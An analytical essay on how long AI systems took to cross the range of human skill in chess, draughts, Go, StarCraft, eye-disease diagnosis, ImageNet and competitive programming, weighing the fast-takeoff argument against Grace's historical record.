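# Has AI been crossing the range of human skill faster over the decades?

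## What does it mean for AI to cross the human range, and how is a crossing timed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gone from worse than a beginner to better than any human at chess, Go and several other tasks. People who study the pace of AI progress want to know how long this takes and whether the time has shortened over the decades.

Some of the apparent speed-up in AI's crossing of the human range could come from starting the clock at different points. The usual summary gives about half a century for chess, a few years for Go, and months for some recent tests. The chess figure covers the time from beginner level to beating everyone. The Go figure tends to start at the level of players who are already very strong, and the figure for a recent test often starts on the day the test was published, whatever AI could do by then.

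### Levels, ratings and tests

The human range at a task runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best human. The usual landmarks are beginner, average, expert and best. A crossing happens when the best AI systems improve from one such level to a higher one, and the crossing time is the calendar time this takes.

"Beginner", "average", "expert" and "best human" are loose benchmarks. The research group AI Impacts points out in *The range of human intelligence* that human performance at most tasks goes down to nothing, because some people, such as someone in a coma, cannot do the task at all. So "beginner" has to mean a person who has learned the rules and is trying. "Average" depends on the group, since the average member of a chess club plays far better than the average adult. An expert is usually a professional. The best human is a single person, and a new champion may be stronger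 than the last.

The Elo rating puts human and machine chess players on one scale of playing strength, computed from wins and losses. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the world champion at 2800. That gap is five steps of 400, so the formula implies odds of about 100,000 to 1. Elo does not measure engineering effort, so gaining a hundred points near the top may take programmers far more work than gaining a hundred near the bottom, or less.

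Most tasks have no such rating, so researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on that benchmark. Passers-by, undergraduates and specialists would set very different baselines on the same chemistry exam, and "human level" could mean any of them.

An AI's overall skill level can also combine very uneven abilities. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of the self-driving cars of its day, which had better reflexes than any driver but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road. Their overall driving fell within the human range, though hardly any part of it resembled a mediocre human's.

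### Three clocks

"Crossing time" can refer to at least three durations. A full crossing is the time AI takes to go from beginner level to above the best human. An upper crossing has the same endpoint but starts at strong amateur or professional level. The third duration runs from the publication of a benchmark to the first time an AI system matches the human baseline.

In Go, the long crossing took much longer than the upper crossing. Alexander timed both from the same record, and both figures are correct. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old with an 11-stone handicap in the program's favour. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. The long crossing, from below that child's level to above one of the best humans, therefore took about twenty years. But as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, so the upper crossing,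 from just below professional level to above Lee, took six months.

Estimating the time for a full crossing from the time for part of it gives shaky results. AI Impacts estimated that AI took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to above the best one. It had no timing for the stretch below that, so it guessed that the distance from beginner to best was at least four times as long and concluded that the full crossing took at least about a decade. This may well be right, but it relies on a guess about distance and an assumption of steady pace, so it should not count the same as a measured crossing.

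The benchmark clock is the one most likely to mislead, because its reading depends on when the benchmark was published. Suppose someone had published a chess benchmark in January 1996 that consisted of a match against Garry Kasparov, the strongest player of the time. IBM's computer Deep Blue won such a match in May 1997, so the benchmark would have lasted sixteen months, and on a chart of benchmarks chess would look like a quick win for AI. Yet the crossing from weak human play to above Kasparov took forty or fifty years, depending on how weak a player counts as the start.

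This third clock doesn't necessarily measure the time between two human levels. On release day, the best AI system may score near zero, below any person who tries, or it may already be just below the baseline. If the baseline is the average score of some group, the clock stops when AI is in the middle of the human range, still below the experts.

A fair test of the speed-up measures each crossing between comparable skill levels. Doing so already shrinks the contrast between chess and Go. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 Elo, somewhat above beginner level, to the world champion's 2800, and that Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. Go still took less time, but the difference is much smaller than that between half a century and a few years.

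### The argument for a quick crossing

People first collected crossing times because of a disagreement about the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out one side in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He instead drew a line that has mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left and continues far to the right.

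Two premises support the diagram. The first is that people deal socially only with other humans, so they mistake the human range for the whole scale. The second is that human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by what Yudkowsky calls engine tweaks, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram in 2006, saying that Einstein belonged far to the right.

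The scale in that essay measures distance between brain designs, not time. To predict time from it, we must also assume that engineers need little work to get from one design to a similar one. AI Impacts describes the argument with this assumption included, in which AI progress around human level will look very fast because so little work separates the ordinary person from the genius.

Yudkowsky later argued, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), that gains in intelligence have not required exponential increases in computing power. He notes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of the top of the human range, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average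 size. This evidence counts against one reason for expecting AI to stall, but it gives no crossing time, and Yudkowsky admits that the brain-size comparison provides very little quantitative information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in holding that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. This claim is about how much room there is above humans, and does not by itself imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. Bostrom addresses speed separately, treating the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. AI therefore improves quickly if effort surges or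 difficulty is low.

The argument is weak on whether difficulty would be low. In the online discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), one reader objected that two of Bostrom's three arguments on this show only how difficulty might seem high when it is low. For example, people might overlook real progress among systems that all seem stupid to them. This possibility is a reason to doubt that progress is as slow as it looks, but it gives little reason to expect fast progress.

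In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom claimed that AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but then passes the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". In the book, he was more cautious and did not rule out a slow rise.

Who is right affects when people would need to prepare. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts researcher who argued the other side, says in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021) that if a fast intelligence explosion is likely, people may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen after it. A slower change would leave time to prepare along the way.

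### Grace's reply

Grace answered in two essays. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) disputes the inference that because human brains are similar, engineering an AI across the range of human ability should be easy. The essay uses the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building a first car from scratch might reason that, since the slow and fast cars are nearly identical, a home-made car that reaches two miles an hour will soon go fast too. This is a mistake because a slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one and can be repaired in an afternoon, while the builder of the home-made car still has to do that design work.

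People may differ in the same way, as better and worse copies of one design. Grace adds a biological reason to expect this. Natural selection removes harmful mutations while new ones keep arising, so the population always carries some, and people vary in ability as a result. This variation would exist however hard it was to design a better brain, so it is poor evidence of that difficulty.

One commenter asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace replied that the state of the art in AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange if a field with so much effort going into it had a good design only in broken, easily repaired versions. That seems right for most machines, but less obviously so for a program that runs on too little hardware, because its design might already be good and need only a bigger computer.

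Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, also examined the past record of AI, which is the better evidence if the argument from brains settles little either way. Chess programs had taken about four decades to improve from roughly beginner level to surpassing Kasparov. Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. The clear cases where AI went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades were mostly easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

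The essay then extends this argument to general AI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. If many narrow skills pass slowly through the human range at different times, combining them should not produce a much faster rise overall. Grace also saw no reason why a more general method should tend to progress faster than a narrow one. So general AI should take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

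The evidence for this was thin, as Grace partly acknowledged. The games are similar enough that they "could easily all be exceptions". The chess chart came from an article apparently written before 1993, so its last part was a projection, though a roughly accurate one. The step about combining skills also assumes that the skills improve separately. If ten skills each take ten years to cross and their starts are spread over twenty years, the whole set takes thirty years, but it would take only ten if one system improved at all of them together.

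Grace also gave reasons why general AI might behave differently from game programs. Progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from better hardware, while progress in general AI might come from better algorithms or more training data. The other possibility is that the methods human brains use get more out of extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, and Grace made a rough estimate of the same figure for brains:

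- The standard deviation of brain size (a unit of spread; in a normal distribution about 84% of people fall below one standard deviation above the mean) is about 10% of the size of the brain. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a brain is therefore a change of about seven standard deviations.
- Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size go with about two of intelligence.
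- One standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo points. If intelligence explains half the variation in chess skill, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth about one of chess, or 300 points.

The 2000 points between a beginner and the world champion take about seven doublings at 300 points per doubling, but somewhere between 33 and 67 at the chess programs' rate. A machine that gained as much from hardware as brains seem to might therefore cross the full range much faster than chess programs did.

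The estimate is fragile, and Grace calls each of the correlations problematic. If intelligence explained half the variance in the strict statistical sense, the answer would be closer to 400 points. More seriously, a correlation between people does not show what effect a bigger brain would have. Yudkowsky cites nearly the same correlation and warns that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could explain it. AI Impacts says the past could also mislead if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because progress may then run on a different timescale from the one that human programmers set.

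Grace's record changed some readers' minds. Alexander, for example, had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing but came to think that the human range might be wide. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would, at a steady pace, need decades more to pass Einstein, and it would spend most of that time crossing the human range.

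AI Impacts later timed individual cases. Its index page, *Range of human performance*, lists chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

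## How long did crossings take in board games, StarCraft and image recognition?

Only a few tasks have dated crossings, and most of the dates come from short reports by AI Impacts (2020). Each report uses a start event, when AI performed at about beginner level, and an end event, when it passed the best human or came close. The table lists these crossings, along with the group's earlier timing for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. The last column shows the result with different dates or levels.

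| Task | Start | End | Crossing time | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: beginner | 2006: above the highest human rating | 49 years | 40 years, ending at Deep Blue's 1997 match |
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961: beginner or better | 1994: about level with the best human | 33 to 38 years | 51 years, from 1956 to the solution of the game in 2007 |
| Go | before 1987: beginner | 2017: above the best human | over 30 years | up to 49 years, starting at the first program in 1968 |
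| StarCraft | 1998: beginner | 2018: high professional | about 20 years | at most 8 years within StarCraft II |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | 2012: median of five untrained people | 2015: one practised person | 3 years | up to 5 years, ending at two people's combined answers |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: just below the average eye doctor | 2016: slightly above | 20 years | unclear, because the 1996 level is doubtful |

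Only the times for the three board games cover the range from beginner to roughly the best human. Dates for reaching beginner level are scarce because programmers like to test their systems on strong opponents. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later attempt at the same exercise, found programs that had been tested only against experts. The list also leaves out any crossing that had not finished by 2020, which could make the later crossings look faster than they were.

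### Chess, and the choice between 1997 and 2006

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from 1957, the year of the Bernstein program, which was apparently the first that could play a complete game. The evidence for the program's strength is an unsourced chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950, which is hard to believe if the first complete program came seven years later.

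The earliest ratings from games against people come a decade after Bernstein's program. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) gives the program MacHack VI a rating of about 1440 in 1966–67, on the United States Chess Federation (USCF) scale. Berliner's own machine, Hitech, reached 2405 in 1988, a gain of 965 points in 22 years, or about 45 a year. Extrapolating that rate back from 1966 gives a rating of roughly 1000 in 1957, a little above beginner level. The start date therefore seems about right, although its source is poor.

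The end date matters more, because there are two good candidates nine years apart. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and six games are far too few to establish a lead that small. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4 to 2 in 1996, so he led 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games.

AI Impacts therefore counts the crossing as complete only when a program's rating passes the highest human rating. On the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, this happened in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above Kasparov's human record of 2851.

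This date depends on how the Swedish association matched its list to human ratings. The list rests on some 90,000 games that programs played against each other (Sonas 2003, *Computers vs computers and humans*, introduction). Those games can't show how well the programs would do against people, so the association shifted the whole list from time to time to match results against human players. In 2000 it cut the ratings by 100 points because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with humans' (Chess Programming Wiki, *SSDF*). The leading program was rated 2759 at the end of 2002. Without the cut, its rating would have been 2859, and the crossing would have ended four years earlier.

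The end date could also be too early. Sonas, a chess statistician, gave heavy weight to games against people when he rated programs. In 2003 the Swedish list ranked the program Shredder first with a rating of 2791, while Sonas rated it 2700 to 2720. Taking the same 70 to 90 points off Rybka's rating would move the end date to 2007 or 2008. Sonas also found that the strongest programs did better than expected against players rated above 2600 and worse than expected against much weaker players, so a program's rating depended partly on whom it played.

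The hardware also differed. The association ran its programs on ordinary home computers, and Rybka earned its 2902 rating on a processor that had been in use on the list since 2001, whereas Deep Blue was a supercomputer built for chess. The best machines therefore probably passed the best human somewhat before a home computer did.

Match results provide a check that doesn't depend on ratings. In *Man vs Machine* (October 2003), Sonas doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the top humans. Although this was six years after Deep Blue, the results at the time supported that doubt. Sonas counted seven consecutive drawn matches between top players and top programs, with neither side winning a match in five years. Programs then won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when one beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

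The best chess machines were roughly level with the best humans for some years after 1997 and clearly ahead by about 2006. The crossing took 49 years if it ends when machines are clearly ahead, in 2006, or 40 years if it ends with a single match win, in 1997. Either endpoint is reasonable if the same one is used for other games.

### Draughts and Go

The start and end dates for draughts are both weakly supported. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts the crossing in 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a draughts program on television. It infers beginner-level play from a story that a demonstration to shareholders raised IBM's share price by fifteen points, which is weak evidence of how well the program played. A history of the game that it quotes is better evidence. According to that history, Samuel's program could easily beat novices by the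 time of the broadcast.

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey didn't win the state title until four years later, and had made his name by beating local players. Still, the program was clearly past beginner level. AI Impacts uses 1961 as its latest start date for the crossing, which gives a length of 33 years. Counting from the Nealey game gives 32.

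The crossing may have ended in 1994, when the program Chinook played the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games, then Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer and Chinook took the title. The draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but they don't show that it was better. Tinsley was far ahead of every other player, so Chinook was probably stronger than everyone else. The latest the crossing could have ended is 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and worked out how to never lose.

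For Go, the end date is much better established than the start date, which is a guess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the end of the crossing in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. As in chess, a short match is weak evidence of which player is stronger, but Grace has a further argument. In October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. A player with an 11% chance in each game would win a best-of-three match about one time in thirty, so the May version was almost certainly better than that. A program was therefore stronger than the best human by October 2017 at the latest.

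The first Go program dates from 1968, and nobody seems to know how well it played. Grace's evidence for when programs reached beginner level comes from estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a successful early program. They suggest that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, but Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

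The full crossing in Go therefore took between 30 and 49 years. If the 1968 program already played like a beginner, as the first complete chess program apparently did, Go took 49 years, the same as chess if the chess crossing ended in 2006. If programs reached beginner level only just before 1987, Go took about two thirds as long. Alexander's figure of twenty years, from the last section, is shorter because it starts in 1997. A program that can beat a child with a large handicap isn't necessarily a beginner, as the child may be a strong player.

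Full crossings took 33 to 38 years in draughts, 40 to 49 in chess and 30 to 49 in Go, listed in the order in which they ended. These figures are compatible with either a modest shortening or none.

### The last stretch in chess and Go

The "few years" for Go refers to crossing the upper part of the human range. By 2011 the Go program Zen held the rank of 5 dan, better than the vast majority of amateurs. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional, in October 2015, Lee Sedol five months later, and Ke Jie in May 2017. Go programs took about six years to get from strong amateur to above the best human, and nineteen months to two years to get there from professional level.

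In chess, the closest match for a strong amateur is a master, a title that starts at a US Chess Federation rating of 2200. According to the Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson*, Bell Laboratories' Belle became the first machine to earn a master's rating in 1982. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory history of Cray Blitz, a rival program, gives Belle's 1983 rating as 2250.

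The chess equivalent of a Go professional is a grandmaster, and the machine to consider is Deep Thought, built by students at Carnegie Mellon University. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) recounts that in August 1988 the machine beat Igor Ivanov, who was generally thought to be as strong as an average grandmaster. In November it tied for first place in a tournament that included several grandmasters and beat one of them, Bent Larsen. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, reported in AIList Digest (1988) that no grandmaster had lost to a computer in a regular tournament before.

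Hsu put Deep Thought's performance over 25 games at about 2660 on the USCF scale. He said USCF ratings ran 70 to 100 points above those of FIDE, the international federation, so the FIDE equivalent is 2560 to 2590. The usual threshold for a grandmaster is 2500. Deep Thought had played only three games against grandmasters, winning one and losing two, but 1988 still looks like a fair date for reaching grandmaster level.

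| Start of the upper crossing | Time to a match win over the top player | Time to clear superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Chess master, 1982 | 15 years (1997) | 24 years (2006) |
| Go strong amateur, about 2011 | 6 years (May 2017) | 6 years (October 2017) |
| Chess grandmaster, 1988 | 8½ years (1997) | 18 years (2006) |
| Go professional, October 2015 | 19 months (May 2017) | 2 years (October 2017) |

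AI crossed the range of human skill faster in Go than in chess, whether the chess crossing ended in 1997 or 2006. The choice of date changes only how much faster. The Go crossing was at least five times as fast when measured from grandmaster or professional level, and between two and a half and four times as fast from strong amateur level.

The amateur comparison is less certain because it depends on how we match ranks in two different games. If Zen in 2011 was equivalent to Hitech in 1988, which was rated 2405, the time from that level to Deep Blue's win in chess falls to nine years, compared with six for Go. The professional comparison is more secure, because the difference would disappear only if chess programs had first reached grandmaster strength in about 1995, and Deep Thought reached it seven years before that.

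Chess took a long time to cross partly because the top human rating rose. Kasparov's international rating was about 2760 when Deep Thought won its prize, less than 200 points above the machine's, and later peaked at 2851. People also learned how to play against computers. Berliner reported in 1988 that about a third of tournament players refused to play Hitech, as they were allowed to, and that about 80% of the rest came well prepared. This was part of the reason Hitech took thirty months to gain its last hundred points. AlphaGo's opponents had little chance to prepare, because it went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie in less than two years.

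Go programs moved quickly only through the top of the range. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes AlphaGo as a big leap after pretty gradual progress. Go programs took at least 24 years, and perhaps as many as 43, to get from beginner level to the level of Zen. Chess programs took 25 years to cover the comparable stretch, from Bernstein's program to Belle. After 2011, Go programs stayed around the level of the strongest amateurs for about four years, until a single project, AlphaGo, took them the rest of the way.

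A speed-up that depends on one project in one game is weak evidence for a trend. Draughts adds a little support, since more than thirty years passed between the win over Nealey, a strong local player, and the draws with Tinsley. The upper crossing therefore got shorter with each game, from draughts to chess to Go, although Nealey was probably weaker than the starting level used for chess or Go. These figures measure the time between results against human players, not training time, such as the hours that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero needed to learn chess.

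### StarCraft and eye disease

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the crossing from the game's release in 1998 to December 2018. On 19 December, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to nil.

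No published result supports the start date for StarCraft. The game came with a computer opponent, but it cheated by seeing what the human was doing at all times. From private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots, Korzekwa has the impression that a programmer could have written a bot from the start that could beat someone who had just learned the game without cheating.

The start and end of the StarCraft crossing also come from different games. The early bots played the original StarCraft with its expansion Brood War, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. In StarCraft II alone, the crossing took at most eight years, and nobody seems to have dated when AI first reached beginner level. Neither figure is much evidence of how fast AI can learn a game, since both are counted from a release date.

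AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, was not the best human player either. He seems to have finished thirteenth in that year's championship standings, so the crossing ends at high professional level, although Korzekwa's summary table labels it "beginner to superhuman". AlphaStar also does worse against people when it is not allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

The data on diabetic retinopathy cover an even smaller part of the human range. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, averaged the results of 14 ophthalmologists and got a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. The first automatic system, from 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. In late 2016 a Google algorithm reached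 97.5% and 93.4%.

Johnson concludes that AI took about ten years to get from just below expert level to slightly above it. But the dates are twenty years apart, and nothing in the account explains the smaller number, so twenty years is the better figure.

Even the claim that AI passed the experts needs care, because 93.4% is below the doctors' 95%. Any such algorithm can trade sensitivity against specificity by changing its threshold for calling an eye diseased. At a stricter threshold, the Google algorithm had sensitivities of 90.3% and 87.0% on two sets of images, with specificities of 98.1% and 98.5%, according to *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning*. Those results beat the average doctor on both measures.

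The evidence for the start of the crossing is much weaker. The 1996 system raised false alarms on 16.5% of healthy cases, over three times the doctors' rate, so "just below expert" is generous. Johnson also lists systems from 2007, 2013 and 2016, with sensitivity and specificity of 86% and 77%, 97% and 59%, and 94% and 72%. If the two figures are added together, all three systems score worse than the 1996 one. The field is unlikely to have got worse for twenty years. The researchers probably tested on different images and defined disease differently, in which case the 1996 result can't be compared directly with the later ones.

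The choice of expert matters too. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports a study in which an algorithm was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists working alone, but only about as accurate as retina specialists. So when the crossing ended in 2016, AI had passed the ordinary eye doctor but perhaps not the best one. The case is still useful because the crossing took two decades over what looks like a narrow range of skill, and ended in the same year that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

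### ImageNet

The shortest crossing in the compilation, on ImageNet, also has the narrowest human range. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 researchers held a yearly contest on 1000 of its categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. A program named five categories for each test image and made an error if none was right. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

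AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the bottom of the human range on five people, a mix of AI Impacts staff and a few friends. They took the test with no time limit and under varying conditions, and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The best program of 2010 did worse than all five. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet passed the median, getting 84.7% right in a version trained on extra data.

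The top of the range is one person's score. Russakovsky, Deng, Su and colleagues, who ran the contest, tested two annotators for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The better one practised on 500 images, then labelled 1500 with a 5.1% error rate. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a program with a 4.94% error rate, the first published result below the human figure. AI Impacts ends the crossing with a slightly better program from later that year, but the crossing takes three years either way.

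Those three years cover a much narrower range of skill than beginner to world champion. The annotators worked at about one image a minute. If they practiced at the same pace, the person at the top of this range had trained for a little over eight hours. A chess player with that much practice is still a beginner, and world champions have usually played since childhood.

The distance is also small by another measure. The median untrained person's error rate was 14 percentage points higher than the practised annotator's, and the rates of the five untrained people spanned 15 points. The second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, made 12.0% errors, slightly more than the best of the untrained five, though on different images. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1000. Much of the gap between the two human levels therefore comes from familiarity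 with the list, which includes 120 breeds of dog. A program gets that familiarity from its training images.

With a stronger human benchmark, the crossing would have taken longer, but perhaps not by much. The two annotators both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. No single person achieved this, and combining their answers assumes that someone always knows which annotator to believe. The 2017 winning program had an error rate of 2.25%, so using the 2.4% benchmark would extend the crossing to five years. However, the 204 images seem to have been easier than average, since the 2014 winner had an error rate of 4.9% on them and 6.7% on the full test. Scaling up the human error rate in proportion gives about 3.3%, and the 2015 winner was already close to that.

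AI Impacts counts at least 14 years from early image classifiers to the level of an untrained person on ImageNet, and then three to the level of a practised annotator. Chess programs, by contrast, spent almost no time below beginner level and 49 years above it. The ImageNet result seems to fit Yudkowsky's picture of a long approach followed by a quick passage through the human range, but a person can cover that range in a day of practice, so it would look narrow next to almost any research effort.

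Passing the annotator also didn't mean that programs could see better than people. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns against that conclusion, and its program still missed 49% of the letter openers. Few people have any reason to become good at sorting photographs into these 1000 categories, so nobody knows what a talented person with years of training would score, as AI Impacts acknowledges. AI took three years to overtake one fairly careful person with a day's practice, and crossing the full range of human skill would have taken at least as long.

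## How fast have language models moved through the human range since 2022?

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to answer questions, solve problems and write programs. Most claims that AI now crosses the human range in months are about these models, and they rest on different kinds of test. Some tests have scores for two or more groups of people, such as students and experts, so we can time how long AI took to cross between their levels. Others have a single human score, so we can tell only when AI reached that level.

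### Competitive programming

Programming contests have the best record because contestants have ratings, as chess players do. Contestants write a program for each problem, and an automatic judge accepts it only if it gives the right answers quickly enough on hidden test cases. The website Codeforces holds frequent contests and rates everyone who enters on an Elo-type scale. According to *FAIR* (2025), the Codeforces grandmaster title starts at 2400, international grandmaster at 2600 and legendary grandmaster at 3000.

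DeepMind's AlphaCode was apparently the first AI system that could compete with people in programming contests. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem and discarded the 99% or so that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by behavior and submitted at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that in simulated entries to ten contests from December 2021, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average, ranging from the top 21% to the top 74%. Its estimated rating was 1238.

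The later ratings in the table come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company's o1 and o3 are "reasoning" models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before answering.

| System | Date of result | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | December 2021 | 1238 | 46% |
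| AlphaCode 2 | 2023 | none reported | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1, tuned for contests | September 2024 | 1807 | 93% |
| o3 (early version) | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The last column is less reliable than the ratings. AlphaCode and o1-preview have nearly the same rating but very different shares, because DeepMind measured AlphaCode's share among the people in ten particular contests. Among everyone who had entered a contest in the previous six months, AlphaCode ranked in the top 28%.

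The crossing time is measured using the best AI systems, so it has to start with AlphaCode, which was well above GPT-4o's level by the end of 2021. AlphaCode 2 was better still. In the table, GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and rated below almost nine tenths of contestants, and seven months later o3 rated above nearly all of them. Comparing only those two models would wrongly suggest that AI crossed almost the whole human range in seven months.

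The best Codeforces rating by a language model rose by 1486 points in the three years from AlphaCode to o3, or almost 500 a year. Chess programs gained about 45 points a year between 1966 and 1988. The two scales differ slightly, since a Codeforces "win" means placing above someone in a large field, but the elevenfold gap is too large for that difference to explain.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure for o3, which OpenAI got by simulating old contests. 

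*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that the best models still had significant limitations, despite reports that they had overtaken elite programmers. Medallists from international contests reviewed the models' failed programs line by line.

The date when AI passed the best human programmers depends on which contest we choose. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and would have come first. But that same year OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). So by late 2025 AI had probably passed the best student teams but not the best individuals.

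The next candidate is March 2026. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system finished first in three live Codeforces rounds that month, and concludes that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers. Two of the three were Division 2 rounds, which Codeforces aims at lower-rated participants, so the claim rests mostly on the third, which was for both divisions.

The AtCoder finals of mid-2026 are more convincing. OpenAI's system won both divisions against twelve of the best programmers in the world. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that in the algorithm division it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.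 This is another reason to date the end of the crossing to 2026 rather than 2025.

With mid-2026 as the end date, AI took about four and a half years to get from the average contestant to above the best. The full crossing from beginner to above the best took longer, because AlphaCode was already better than a beginner. It probably didn't take many more years, since language models had only recently learned to write short working programs. AI took about a year and a half to get from international grandmaster level, where o3 was in December 2024, to above the best. If the simulated contests overstated o3's skill, AI reached that level later and this last stretch was shorter.

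The International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for school pupils, provides a live test of language models. In 2024 a version of o1 scored 213 points and placed in the 49th percentile. In 2025 an OpenAI system ranked sixth, behind five of the 330 human contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a system from the chip maker Nvidia scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human. Nvidia's team later repeated the test with its standard method, and the average score of those runs also beat the best human's.

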